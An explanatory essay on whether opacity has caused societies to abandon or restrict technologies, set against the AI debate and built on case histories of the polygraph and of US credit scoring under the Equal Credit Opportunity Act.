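# Has opacity ever led a society to abandon or restrict a technology?

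## What would show that opacity ended a technology?

A system is opaque when the people who must rely on, check or contest its output cannot find out how the system produced it. Opacity now comes up mostly in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), because many AI systems work by methods that even their builders cannot follow step by step. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) classes all systems based on neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots, as opaque both in practice and in principle. Some people expect courts, legislatures and customers to refuse systems that nobody can explain, while others expect everyone to complain for a while and then get used to them.

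Opacity is much older than AI, so we can check both predictions against history. Societies have accepted some machines, tests and formulas that almost nobody could understand, and have abandoned or restricted others, including the lie detector. But a rejected technology usually had more than one problem. It may have been inaccurate, unfair, expensive or politically awkward as well as opaque, so we can't conclude that its use ended because it was opaque.

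### Four kinds of opacity

Most discussions of opacity start from Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine thinks*. It distinguishes deliberate secrecy by a company or state, technical illiteracy, and the opacity that comes from machine learning itself, in which a computer derives its rules from examples instead of getting them from a programmer. These three kinds can be called secrecy, lay opacity and complexity.

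Secrecy is opacity that exists because an owner withholds a method it could disclose. A soft-drink company, for example, could easily publish its secret recipe. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, point out that secrecy has little to do with computers. Firms hide methods to protect an investment, or because people who know the rules may game them, and both motives apply equally to a committee using a paper checklist.

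A method has lay opacity when specialists can follow it but the people affected cannot. For example, anyone may read the formula behind a pension statement, and an actuary could check it quickly, but few pensioners could.

Complexity is the kind of opacity that remains after full disclosure because no person can follow the computation, as with a computer weather forecast. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) quotes the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who wrote that most steps in computer simulations are "not open to direct inspection and verification". By Selbst and Barocas's usable threshold, a person understands a model, in a minimal sense, if they can work out in their head what output a given input would produce. This is easy when the output rises steadily with the input, always moves in the same direction, never jumps, and depends on two or three variables. It gets harder as a model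 loses these properties, and eventually becomes impossible.

Burrell's division needs one more category for historical purposes, because many opaque technologies do not compute anything. That category is unknown mechanism, where people can see that something works but nobody knows why. *Intellectual Debt* (Zittrain, 2022) gives the example of modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, whose package insert states that the mechanism "is unknown". Aspirin's mechanism was also unknown from the drug's discovery in 1897 until 1995. In such cases the knowledge does not exist yet, so the opacity comes neither from an owner's secrecy nor from a computation too long to follow. Selbst and Barocas add a similar category, the "nonintuitive", for statistical rules that anyone can read but for which nobody can give a sensible reason.

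Authors use different terms for these kinds of opacity. In *Through A Glass, Darkly*, Chesterman (2020) uses "complex" for systems that an expert could explain, which is lay opacity, and "natural" for what is called complexity above. Chesterman's scheme is useful because it matches remedies to kinds of opacity. A court order can deal with secrecy and an expert witness with lay opacity, but neither helps much with a system that no expert can follow. A system can also be opaque in several ways at once. If a company publishes the code of a secret and very large model, the model is still complex even though it is no longer secret.

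### What can happen to an opaque technology

Suppose that a city uses a purchased program to decide who gets a parking permit for disabled drivers. Applicants fill in a form, the program returns a yes or a no, and neither the applicants nor the clerks can find out why. People complain. The possible responses run from severe to mild:

1. Abandonment: the city, a court or a legislature ends the use of the program, and clerks decide again.
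2. A ban on some uses: the program may grant permits but may not refuse them.
3. Use on conditions: the program may refuse, provided that a clerk reviews each refusal and writes down a reason.
4. Replacement by a readable version: the city swaps the program for a one-page table of points that gives much the same answers.
5. Disclosure only: the city publishes the method and carries on using it.
6. No change.

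A society restricts a technology when it keeps the technology in service but bans some uses or sets conditions on its use.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) defines abandonment as a decision to stop developing, deploying or using an algorithm because of its harms or potential harms. That definition suits a study of harmful algorithms, but here it would partly assume the answer because it includes the reason for stopping. It is safer to record that a use ended and ask separately why.

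"Disclosure only" also covers a wide range of requirements. De Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, argues that any call for transparency must specify what the owner should disclose (the data, the construction of the model, or its use in decisions) and to whom (an oversight body, the people affected, or everyone). De Laat favours full disclosure to oversight bodies alone, because publication can expose private data, help people game the system and hurt a firm's competitive position, while the public may gain little from a model it cannot interpret.

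Replacing an opaque technology with a readable version that performs about as well can be better evidence of attitudes to opacity than abandoning the technology. Abandonment removes the opacity, the errors, the cost and the vendor at once, so it doesn't show which of them people minded. Replacement changes little except the opacity.

### The causal test

Researchers cannot rerun history with a more transparent version of a technology to test whether opacity ended it. In *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (1991), the political scientist James Fearon argued that when experiments are impossible, analysts have only two ways to assess a proposed cause. They can imagine the cause absent and ask whether the effect would still have happened, or they can look for actual cases that are similar except that the cause is missing.

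To test whether opacity ended a technology, we can imagine the same technology, with the same error rate and the same treatment of different groups, but with its workings visible to the people who relied on it, checked it or contested it. If it would have survived in that form, opacity made the difference. Otherwise, something else was enough to end it.

Holding accuracy and fairness fixed is artificial, since people tend to repair the faults they can see, but without that condition the test would credit readability with the effects of those repairs. The test also risks what Levy, in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, calls "counterfactuals of convenience", imagined histories that an author builds to support a conclusion already reached. According to Levy, the best counterfactuals start from a clearly specified and plausible alternative world. Such a world is easy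 to specify for a secret formula, because the owner already had a readable version. It is nearly impossible to specify for an unknown mechanism, because a readable version would have required a scientific discovery that nobody had made. The test is therefore much more reliable for secrecy than for unknown mechanisms. For complexity, its reliability falls somewhere in between, depending on whether a simpler model of equal accuracy was available at the time.

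Three sorts of evidence could help show that opacity ended a technology. The most direct is the reason that legislators or judges gave in a statute or judgment. It is strongest where they objected to the opacity itself and said that they needed no proof of error. But stated reasons can be incomplete. Johnson and colleagues, who worked from public documents, suspected that organisations also had unpublished reasons, such as pressure from shareholders or financial projections. The law also affects which reasons people give. An applicant with no legal right to an explanation will complain of error even if the real grievance was the lack of an explanation. An agency embarrassed by a costly failure may also prefer to talk about transparency.

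What happens after disclosure is often better evidence than anything the parties said. If the owner discloses the method, nobody finds much wrong with it, and the complaints die down, opacity was probably the grievance. If disclosure reveals a defect that leads people to abandon the system, the explanation is the defect rather than opacity. If critics continue exactly as before, they were probably objecting to any use of the system.

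The remaining evidence comes from comparison with a similar technology that met a different fate. If one country drops an opaque machine and its neighbour keeps the same machine, opacity cannot have been sufficient by itself, and the analyst has to look for what differed between the two countries, perhaps the law or a scandal. Fearon warns that the cases may differ in ways the analyst has not considered, and that if those differences go along with the proposed cause, the analyst will credit the cause with their effects. This could happen with opaque systems, because an owner who hides a method may also have tested it badly, and the analyst could then blame opacity for the effects of poor testing.

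### Opacity as the ground and opacity as a cover

Two very different histories of the permit program could produce the same headline. Suppose it handles 1,000 applications a year. Doctors re-examine 200 of the applicants and agree with the program about 190 of them, which is as often as they agree with each other, and no group of applicants fares worse than another. A woman whom the program turned down sues the city, and the judge ends the program because nobody can tell her why it refused her. The judge has not looked for a mistake or found one. Opacity is the ground here, because the program ended for being impossible to examine, whether or not it made mistakes.

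In the other history, no doctor has re-examined anyone. The same woman sues, and the judge orders the vendor to hand over the code. An engineer finds that the program treats a blank answer to the question about walking distance as "no difficulty", and so has been turning away 80 people a year who left it blank. The city cancels the contract because of this defect, which the program's opacity had hidden.

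A newspaper could report either event as the end of a "black box", but the causal test distinguishes them. A readable program as accurate as the first one would have stayed in use, whereas a readable program with the blank-box rule would still have been dropped, probably within weeks, because the first clerk to look would have seen the problem. Opacity therefore kept the technology in use longer in the second history, and counting that case as a society rejecting opacity gets the effect backwards. Conversely, an equally opaque program without the defect would have been dropped in the first history but not in the second.

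Chesterman gives a reason to expect opacity to be cover for another fault in some settings and the ground for restriction in others. As cover, opacity can let inferior decisions escape scrutiny or hide impermissible ones, such as decisions based on race. It can also make a decision illegitimate where how the answer is reached matters as much as the answer. Chesterman's best example is a court's judgment. Drug regulators, by contrast, approve a drug on the results of clinical trials even when its mechanism is unclear. If this is right, opacity should be the ground for restriction mainly where an institution owes people reasons.

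Some cases will fall between the two. A judge might end the permit program because the city never showed that it was accurate and the vendor's secrecy stopped anyone else from finding out. Opacity is still the ground for that ruling, since nobody has found an error. But validation, which means testing a system's outputs against known outcomes without needing to understand how it works, would have satisfied this judge, though not one who wanted to hear the reason for a particular refusal. The difference matters a good deal for AI, because developers can often supply test results for systems whose individual outputs they cannot explain.

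### Kroll's objection

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, rejects much of this vocabulary. Kroll argues that "no system is wholly inscrutable", and that treating opacity as a property of a machine is a category error that diverts attention from the people who run it. Kroll reasons that people build software for a purpose, and that somebody judges it fit for that purpose before it is used. That person had reasons, or should have had them. Kroll concludes that outsiders can understand any system through its goals and design, and by measuring its inputs, outputs and results. If they cannot, it is because those in control withheld the information or never gathered it. Kroll applies this argument even to complex systems, noting that aviation systems are extremely complex and still come with robust guarantees of safety. Kroll considers it malpractice to field a tool that nobody has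 properly validated.

Kroll concedes that learned models are generally hard to understand as mechanisms, that the people who need design records usually cannot get them, and that outside audits can never be guaranteed to reveal how a program works.

The objection is strong when the opacity comes from secrecy. A court that ends the use of a secret formula is responding to an owner's choice, so the case is little evidence of how the court would treat an owner who disclosed everything and still could not explain the result. The objection is weaker when the opacity comes from complexity. The aviation example shows that engineers can validate a complex system, but not that they can follow how it works. The woman without a permit may learn what the program was for and how often it is right, and still not know why it refused her. The appeal to design is also harder to apply to a neural network,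 because a training procedure, not a designer, settles most of the details. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the opacity of a network's predictions from the opacity of the learning that produced them, and argues that complexity may be a major source of the latter. Where that holds, the records of the design process leave part of the learning unexplained. Kroll's argument is still a good reason to ask, in every case, who could have ended the opacity and why they did not.

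### The cases that leave no record

Even if we judged every known case correctly, we could still draw the wrong conclusion, because the known cases are not a fair sample. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, gives an example from economics. Scholars studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which had all grown fast and kept their labour movements weak, and concluded that repressing labour helps growth. When Geddes added the slow-growing developing countries, the relationship disappeared, because many of them repressed labour too. Similarly, a set of cancelled technologies that were all opaque proves very little if the surviving technologies were just as opaque.

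Collections of cases about algorithms have this bias. Johnson and colleagues examined 40 systems, of which 24 had been dropped and the rest were still running, so they did include survivors. But all 40 had attracted calls for their abandonment, which left out any system that nobody had contested. The selection also favoured cases with plenty of public documentation.

Two groups are missing as a result. The first is opaque technologies that people accepted without protest, which generate no lawsuits and few news stories. Leaving them out makes opacity look more dangerous to a technology than it is. The second is quiet refusals to adopt a technology, which leave even less evidence. A hospital whose doctors dislike a program they cannot follow may never buy it, so there is no contract to cancel or court judgment to read. Omitting these refusals understates the importance of opacity. A historian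 can partly fill the first gap by looking for opaque technologies that succeeded. The second gap is harder to fill because there is often no event to find, only surveys and purchasing records where somebody happened to keep them.

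## Why was the lie detector barred from courts and most workplaces but kept by security agencies?

Most American courts refuse to admit results from the polygraph, or lie detector, as evidence. In 1988 Congress banned most private employers from using it, but American security agencies kept testing their own staff with it. The machine was equally opaque in all three settings, so opacity alone cannot explain the difference.

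### How a polygraph test works

A lie detector, or polygraph, records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and the electrical conductance of the skin, according to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review commissioned by the US government. Early machines drew the readings with pens on a moving strip of paper, and examiners still call the record a chart. The examiner infers lying by comparing the body's reactions to different questions, because no particular mark on the chart indicates a lie.

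Suppose a shop owner suspects a cashier of taking $500 from the till. *The Specific Incident Exemption of the Employee Polygraph Protection Act* (Cullen, 1990) describes the three phases of the polygraph test. In the pretest interview, the examiner goes over the questions with the cashier and tries to convince her that the machine will detect any lie. The examiner may ask her to lie about something trivial and then show her that the machine detected it. The National Research Council points out that these demonstrations sometimes involve deceiving the examinee. The examiner then attaches the sensors and asks a series of yes-or-no questions several times, often with pauses of 15 to 20 seconds. Afterwards, the two discuss the result, and the cashier can offer innocent explanations for her reactions.

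The relevant question is "Did you take the $500?" An innocent cashier might react strongly to it because someone has accused her of theft. The examiner therefore adds control questions about vaguer wrongdoing in the past, such as whether she has ever stolen a small object from work. Examiners assume that almost everybody has done something like this, and that a "no" is probably a lie. In theory, an innocent cashier will worry more about the control questions, and a guilty one will worry more about the $500. The examiner scores her as deceptive if she reacts more strongly to the relevant questions, and passes her if she reacts more strongly to the control questions. If there is little difference, the result is inconclusive.

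Before 1988, employers mostly screened job applicants with an older, cruder lie detector test, which compares reactions to relevant questions with reactions to neutral ones such as "Is today Tuesday?" It has no control questions to allow for nervousness about being accused. Another format, the concealed information test, presents several possible details of a crime and looks for a reaction to the true one. Employers cannot use it to screen applicants because it requires a known crime with details familiar only to the culprit and the investigators.

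### Where the opacity lies

Anyone can see on the chart that the cashier's pulse rose after the question about the $500. The conclusion that she lied depends on several further conditions, which the National Research Council sets out. Lying about the money must cause a mental state that the control questions do not cause. That state must produce particular bodily changes, the instrument must measure them, and the scoring must isolate the changes caused by lying. The same pattern must also not result from anything unrelated to lying.

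Psychologists have proposed several theories to support these steps. Conflict theory holds that the habit of answering honestly conflicts with the motive to hide the truth, which produces an unusually large reaction. Conditioned response theory holds that people learn while growing up to associate lying with emotion, so a relevant question sets off that emotion in a liar. The Council found that nobody had investigated any of these theories in detail for polygraph testing. It also found that anxiety about the test can cause the same bodily changes as lying. There was evidence that truthful people may react as liars are expected to if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others believe they are guilty.

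The mechanism of a drug like modafinil is also unknown, but scientists disagreed about whether the polygraph worked, not just about why.

The examiner's judgment adds to the difficulty. Examiners often choose the control questions and set the mood of the interview, and they may form an impression of the person before the sensors go on, so two examiners could give the same person rather different tests. Some information is also kept secret. Some manufacturers ignored the Council's requests to explain how their equipment measured the body's responses, even though the Council offered to sign binding confidentiality agreements, and some developers of computer scoring programs withheld their algorithms. Examiners also keep parts of their method secret, because a suspect who understands the test may be able to beat it.

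### The courts

The leading early ruling, *Frye v. United States* (1923), concerned an ancestor of the polygraph that measured only blood pressure. A jury had convicted James Frye of second-degree murder after the trial judge refused to let an expert testify about a deception test Frye had taken. The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal, holding that a scientific technique must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs" and that physiologists and psychologists had not accepted this one.

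Under the test in *Frye v. United States*, which depends on the opinion of specialists, a method that no juror could follow would pass if specialists trusted it. The lack of a theory of how it worked mattered only indirectly, as one reason specialists might not trust the method.

Other judges came closer to objecting to opacity itself. In *Boeche v. State* (1949), a majority of the Nebraska Supreme Court worried that a lawyer could cross-examine the examiner about qualifications and procedures, but not the machine. An earlier New York trial, *People v. Kenny* (1938), had shown why this might matter. The judge admitted lie detector evidence from a psychologist who called the method "100 per cent efficient and accurate". According to the legal scholar Marion Oswald, a lawyer later polled the jurors, and six regarded the evidence as conclusive proof, while five said they had accepted it without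 question. Since the jurors could not check the machine, they relied on the expert's confidence in it.

In 1993 the U.S. Supreme Court replaced the *Frye* test in federal courts with a broader inquiry into whether expert evidence is relevant and reliable. Some federal appeal courts then dropped their automatic bans on polygraph evidence, and the Supreme Court considered such a ban in *United States v. Scheffer* (1998). Edward Scheffer, an airman who worked as a drug informant, gave a urine sample in April 1992 that contained methamphetamine. A few days later, he told an Air Force polygraph examiner that he had not used drugs since enlisting, and the examiner saw no deception. Scheffer wanted to present this result at his court-martial, but a military rule excluded all polygraph evidence.

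Eight of the nine justices upheld the rule. Justice Thomas gave three reasons for it: nobody had established that polygraphs were reliable, a polygraph expert might replace the jury in judging truthfulness, and arguments about the test would drag out trials. Only the point about reliability won a majority. Thomas cited studies that put the accuracy of the control question method at 87 percent and others that put it close to chance. Four justices who agreed with the result rejected the argument about juries because they thought it demeaned jurors.

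One sentence in the majority's reasoning does bear on opacity. Thomas wrote that there is "simply no way to know in a particular case" whether the examiner's conclusion is accurate. Even with an average accuracy of 87 percent, the court-martial could not have determined, from that figure or from Scheffer's chart, whether he was among the other 13 percent. But Thomas gave this as a reason to doubt the test's reliability, and did not suggest that courts should exclude an accurate test because nobody could explain it.

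The dissenter, Justice Stevens, replied that polygraphs were 85 to 90 percent accurate in many studies. He added that most of the errors were innocent people wrongly judged to be lying, which made a pass like Scheffer's more trustworthy than a fail. He and the four concurring justices also found the government inconsistent. Its lawyer, Michael Dreeben, had told the U.S. Supreme Court of "inherent doubts" about polygraph reliability while other officials were using polygraphs to make security decisions. The majority answered that screening staff has less severe consequences than a criminal trial.

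### The workplace

Private employers had meanwhile become the polygraph's biggest customers. One study estimated that 300,000 Americans took a test in 1974. Cullen cites a Senate hearing estimate that employers were giving about two million tests a year by the mid-1980s. Forty-one states regulated the practice, but an employer in a strict state could send workers to a laxer one for testing. Congress had considered nearly fifty bills before it passed the *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*.

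The Act forbids most private employers to require, request or even suggest a lie detector test, or to use the results of one. Its exemptions are broad:

- Federal, state and local governments may test as before, and federal agencies may test certain contractors in defence and intelligence work.
- Security firms may test applicants for jobs guarding sensitive sites or valuables, and drug companies may test applicants who would handle controlled substances.
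- Any employer may ask an employee to take a test during an investigation of a specific loss, such as a theft, if the employee had access to the property and the employer has a reasonable suspicion, which it must put in writing.

A government abstract of Cross's 1989 article, *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, credits the Act with eliminating 85 percent of tests. That figure looks like a forecast. Cullen wrote only that the Act "should" end about 85 percent of private testing, and cited a Senate committee's breakdown: 70 percent of tests screened applicants, 15 percent were random tests of existing staff, and 15 percent concerned specific incidents. Congress banned the first two uses for most employers, and together they make up 85 percent. If the figure of two million tests a year is also right, the Act should have stopped around 1.7 million of them, minus those that exempt industries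 continued to run.

Congress could draw on *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing*, a 1983 review by its Office of Technology Assessment. A House committee had requested the review because the Reagan administration planned to test many more federal employees. The committee asked only whether the polygraph worked, so the review didn't cover privacy or ethics. For criminal investigations, the review found ten acceptable field studies, in which examiners correctly identified an average of 86 percent of the guilty and 76 percent of the innocent. Results varied widely, and in one study examiners called three-quarters of the innocent people deceptive. For screening, the review found almost no relevant research and concluded that nobody had shown the polygraph to be valid. It also found that researchers had done very little to develop a theory of how the test works.

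The Senate committee found "some evidence of validity" for tests about specific incidents but had serious doubts about screening, and its bill regulated the former and banned the latter. The machine and the examiners were much the same in both uses, and both lacked a theory of how the test worked. The evidence of accuracy differed, and the law for most employers reflected that difference.

Coercion and intrusion were also reasons for the restrictions. The brewer Coors had required employees to say whether they were Communists and whether they had ever been "involved with homosexuals". One Senate witness estimated that the test labelled 400,000 honest workers a year as deceptive, and that they suffered at work as a result. The Act therefore bans questions about religion, politics, race, sex and unions, lets the examinee stop the test at any time, and requires employers to have further evidence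 before punishing anyone over a specific loss.

Politics also played a part. The American Polygraph Association (1988), which represents examiners, blamed the Act on years of union lobbying, and said that Congress turned to private employers after several spy cases had shown the value of government testing. The association had an obvious interest in that account, but it does help explain the exemptions. Accuracy cannot explain them, because security firms and drug companies may still screen applicants, a use for which the Senate committee found no good evidence. Cullen adds that the committees in charge of the bill had no jurisdiction over intelligence work, and that the Constitution already gave government employees some protection.

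These reasons rarely include lack of explanation as a separate complaint. Where private testing remained legal, the U.S. Congress required employers to give employees the examiner's written conclusion, the questions and the charted responses before acting against them. The cashier could take her chart to another examiner and dispute the reading, but she still could not find out why a raised pulse should count as a lie. The Act does not require anyone to tell her.

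### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council reexamined polygraph screening after Congress ordered tests for thousands of staff in the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. From 57 studies, the Council concluded that tests about specific incidents could distinguish lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least among people untrained in beating them. It judged the research to be of low quality and expected real screening to be less accurate.

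The Council gave the example of an agency that tests 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. It assumed that the test scores 0.90 on an accuracy index where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a higher score than the research gives any reason to expect. The agency must still decide how strong a reaction counts as a fail.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
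| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Spies as a share of those who fail | 0.5% | 4.9% |

In the example, ten of the 10,000 employees are spies. At the sensitive setting, the test catches eight of them but also wrongly fails 16 percent of the loyal staff, or about 1,600 people. Investigators would have to clear about 200 innocent people for each spy they found. Raising the threshold spares most of the innocent but misses eight of the ten spies. To catch eight spies with only eight false alarms, the test would need a false alarm rate about 200 times lower than 16 percent.

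This arithmetic doesn't depend on opacity, because a test with the same error rates would give the same results even if everyone understood how it worked. The Council called the choice "unacceptable" for the department's employees.

Opacity does matter in another part of the Council's argument, because validating a test for something rare and hidden partly depends on understanding how the test works. Researchers can test a polygraph on students who have committed a pretend theft, but they cannot easily test it on a sample of known spies. The results therefore come from people and situations unlike the ones that matter, and only a sound theory of why the test works could justify applying them to spies. A spy may also have trained to control the reactions the machine measures, and without a theory nobody can be confident that the training will fail.

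### Why the agencies kept it

Security agencies could use the polygraph even if it did not detect lies. The National Security Agency gave almost half of all federal polygraph tests in 1982. It told the Office of Technology Assessment that it did not use the ordinary division into truthful and deceptive results, and that what people said in the interviews before and after the test mattered most. Someone who expects the machine to expose a secret may confess it first. Expecting a test may also deter people from applying for the job or breaking the rules.

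The National Research Council accepted that the polygraph probably has some of these benefits, and that examinees sometimes admit to serious offences that background checks have missed. But the benefits depend on examinees believing that the machine works. The Council found no evidence that a real polygraph produces more confessions than a fake one that the examinee believes is real. It also warned that officials may come to believe in the polygraph too, and relax other precautions once an employee has passed.

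Evidence about the polygraph's accuracy seems to have eventually changed one agency's practice. In October 2006 the Department of Energy stopped using the test to screen applicants and staff without specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2007). The department described its new rules as more in line with the Council's recommendations, but it did not give up the polygraph altogether. Other agencies were still widely testing potential recruits when Oswald wrote in 2019.

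Britain uses the polygraph similarly to monitor offenders. The Offender Management Act 2007 lets the government make polygraph tests a condition of release for some sex offenders in England and Wales, and in 2021 Parliament allowed the same for some terrorist and domestic abuse offenders. Under the 2007 Act, prosecutors may not use an offender's statements or physical reactions during the test as evidence against them in a criminal case. Supporters point to studies in which sex offenders disclosed more when they faced testing or the threat of it, though again a convincing fake machine might provide the same benefit.

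### Oswald's comparison with machine learning

Oswald calls the lie detector the original "black box" and sees its history as a warning about machine learning. Enthusiasts promoted both technologies as more scientific than fallible human judgment, and fiction led the public to overestimate both. Both also depend on large assumptions, the polygraph that lying shows up in the body and machine learning that data can capture everything relevant about a person. Oswald expects machine learning, like the polygraph, "to expand to fill whatever gap is available", and recommends setting standards of scientific validity for each context and banning uses that don't meet them.

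The history of the polygraph supports part of this. Most courts excluded the machine, but it spread through workplaces, and half a century passed between the *Kenny* trial and the federal Act. But the Act shows that a legislature can restrict an unregulated practice even after an industry has grown around it, and despite opposition from employers and the Justice Department.

The comparison is weaker on opacity, because a polygraph chart involves no computation too long to follow, and a simple rule can turn it into a verdict. The problem is the lack of a reason to believe the rule. A large machine-learning model is opaque because it is complex, but its developers can often validate it thoroughly. A bank that uses one to predict which borrowers will repay finds out within a few years how often it was right. A counterintelligence officer who passes 8,394 employees may never learn that two of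 them were spies. Oswald's warning applies best to programs that claim to detect deception or emotion, or to predict rare and hidden acts, because their users often cannot learn the true answer either.

### Would a readable polygraph have survived?

To test whether opacity caused the restrictions, we can imagine a polygraph with the same error rates but visible workings. This is hard, as it is for any unknown mechanism, and a theory that separated lying from fear would probably have helped examiners remove some of the errors. But if the error rates had stayed the same, the polygraph would probably have been restricted in much the same way. The majority in *Scheffer* would still have had studies that put its accuracy anywhere from 87 percent to a coin toss. Congress would still have heard about honest workers who lost jobs and about questions on their sex lives. Courts excluded the polygraph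 mainly because of its errors, and Congress restricted it in the workplace mainly because of errors and coercion together.

An accurate polygraph that nobody could explain would probably have done better in court. Specialists could have accepted it, as *Frye* required, and the unreliability argument that won a majority in *Scheffer* (1998) would not have applied. Concerns about cross-examination and the jury's role would have remained, but only four justices in *Scheffer* relied on the jury's role. The outcome in the workplace is harder to guess, because a machine that reliably exposed an employee's politics might have alarmed Congress more than an unreliable one did.

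Opacity still had some effect, because the lack of a theory made the test's accuracy harder to establish and the makers' secrecy obstructed scientists who tried to assess it. In the security agencies, opacity probably helped the polygraph survive, because its value there depends on people believing it can detect what they are hiding. An applicant who knew how easily fear can look like a lie, or that an inert box might work as well, would have less reason to confess.

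## What did the duty to give reasons do to credit scoring in the United States?

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had a stricter duty to explain their decisions than the polygraph law places on employers. Lenders who refuse an application must give the applicant specific reasons, even if the refusal was accurate and fair. Because this duty doesn't depend on anyone finding an error, lending is a good place to look for a restriction based on opacity itself.

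### From the loan officer to the scorecard

Before credit scoring, a loan officer read the application, perhaps telephoned the employer, and decided whether the applicant seemed likely to repay. Lenders also applied crude rules of thumb. One Chicago bank, for example, withdrew a credit service from customers when they turned 63. A loan officer could always give a refused applicant a reason, but nobody could check whether it was the real one.

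A scorecard replaces most of that judgment with a point total. Statisticians compare a lender's past borrowers who repaid with those who did not, and look for answers on the application form that were more common in one group. The retailer Montgomery Ward gave Congress an example in 1975. Owning a home would help to tell the groups apart if homeowners held 90 percent of the good accounts but only 20 percent of the bad ones, while sex would be useless if 60 percent of both groups were men. Each useful answer earns points, and the lender accepts applicants whose total reaches a cutoff. On one scale from the 1970s, every 20 points doubled the odds of repayment, from ten good borrowers for each bad one at scores of 200 to 219 to twenty at 220 to 239.

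In 1956, the engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac founded the company that made scorecards a business. Two years later they wrote to the fifty biggest lenders and only one replied, according to Rona-Tas's *Credit assessment as formalized vaticination*. Large retailers took up scoring in the 1960s. Banks held back, partly because they feared losing the freedom to lend to whomever they liked. Scoring spread quickly after 1974, especially for credit cards, where the loans were too small to justify a long investigation.

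Sellers of credit scoring promised better predictions than a loan officer could make, but Rona-Tas found surprisingly little direct evidence of this from lending. There was better evidence from other fields, where a review of 136 studies comparing formulas with expert judgment found that up to half favoured the formula and at most one in seven favoured the expert. Lenders also had trouble measuring the accuracy of their own systems, because a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. They could more easily see that scoring was cheap, fast and consistent.

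A scorecard is simple enough that anyone with the table of points can work out a score by hand. Lenders kept the tables secret, so applicants couldn't do this. Even an applicant who obtained the table might not have understood why an answer earned the points it did.

### Correlation without explanation

Early critics concentrated on these unexplained points. In *Discrimination in Screening of Credit Applicants* (1978), Capon argued that point systems may be objective and still let creditors discriminate arbitrarily. In *Credit scoring systems* (1982), Capon objected that the systems used whatever correlated with repayment, whether or not anyone could explain the connection. Fair and Isaac's company would probably have accepted that description, since its analysts had no theory of why people default and saw no need for one.

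Rona-Tas argues that refused applicants need a causal explanation to know what to do differently, and that a lender might be unable to give one even after disclosing everything about its model. In Selbst and Barocas's terms, such a model is readable but nonintuitive.

Some officials wanted to end credit scoring. In 1974 the US Commission on Civil Rights recommended that lenders assess every application individually, without using statistical findings, which would have ruled out scorecards. Representative Leonor Sullivan, who led the House subcommittee on the subject, also wanted lenders to look at the individual rather than the losses of a class of debtors. At the hearings, an official of the Federal Trade Commission described a finance company's scorecard in which a white applicant might get seven points, an applicant of Spanish origin four, and a black applicant none. The company, Household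 Finance, replied that the scorecard was an experiment it had dropped in 1970.

Congress regulated credit scoring rather than banning it. It wanted to forbid certain grounds for refusing credit but otherwise let lenders decide whom to trust. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covered sex and marital status, and amendments in 1976 added race, religion, national origin, age and the receipt of public assistance, among others. Banning scorecards would also have returned decisions to loan officers, whose prejudices were harder to detect, whereas a regulator can read a scorecard and see whether it awards points for race.

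The rules even gave scoring a privileged position. Regulation B, which puts the Act into effect, recognises systems that are "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". According to Rona-Tas, a lender qualifies by comparing creditworthy and noncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, using accepted statistical methods, and revalidating the system periodically. These requirements concern validation, so a factor can meet all of them even if nobody knows why it predicts repayment.

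In July 1979 the Federal Reserve, which then wrote Regulation B, was still asking the public how to apply its discrimination rules to scoring, as the title of its *Staff paper on issues involved in the Boards request for public comment* (1979) indicates. A month earlier the Senate had held hearings, published as the Senate Banking Committee's *Credit card redlining* (1979). According to Rona-Tas, Fair argued there that lenders should be free to use any variable that improved prediction, including race and religion. Congress kept the existing bans but did not require the permitted variables to make sense as predictors.

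### The duty to state reasons

The 1976 amendments also made lenders explain refusals. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which now writes Regulation B, sets out what an explanation must contain:

- The lender must state the principal reasons, and they must be specific. It is not enough to tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score or to meet the lender's internal standards.
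- The reasons must be factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It must disclose "age of automobile", for example, even if the applicant cannot see what an old car has to do with repaying a loan.

The lender can send the reasons with the refusal or tell applicants that they can ask for them. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders that relied on a credit score to disclose the key factors that lowered it, usually up to four. Disclosing those factors does not satisfy the duty to explain the refusal.

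Congress had several purposes in requiring lenders to give reasons. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the 1976 Senate report, which called the duty "a strong and necessary adjunct to the antidiscrimination purpose of the legislation". The senators expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. They also wanted applicants to learn why they fell short, for instance because they had recently changed jobs or already owed too much. Applicants who knew the reason could also correct mistakes in their files. The senators expected some benefit to competition as well.

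None of these purposes requires applicants to understand the formula, so the law addressed only part of Capon's objection. Applicants would learn which correlations had counted against them, but nobody had to explain those correlations.

Even this limited duty caused trouble for lenders. Montgomery Ward had defended scoring before Congress in more technical detail than any other company. According to the Department of Justice's *The Attorney General's Report to Congress* (1980), the government sued the company in May 1979, alleging that it gave refused applicants vague or misleading reasons, cited factors it had not considered, and left out factors it had considered. Montgomery Ward agreed to pay $175,000, give proper reasons, and stop using zip codes to evaluate applications.

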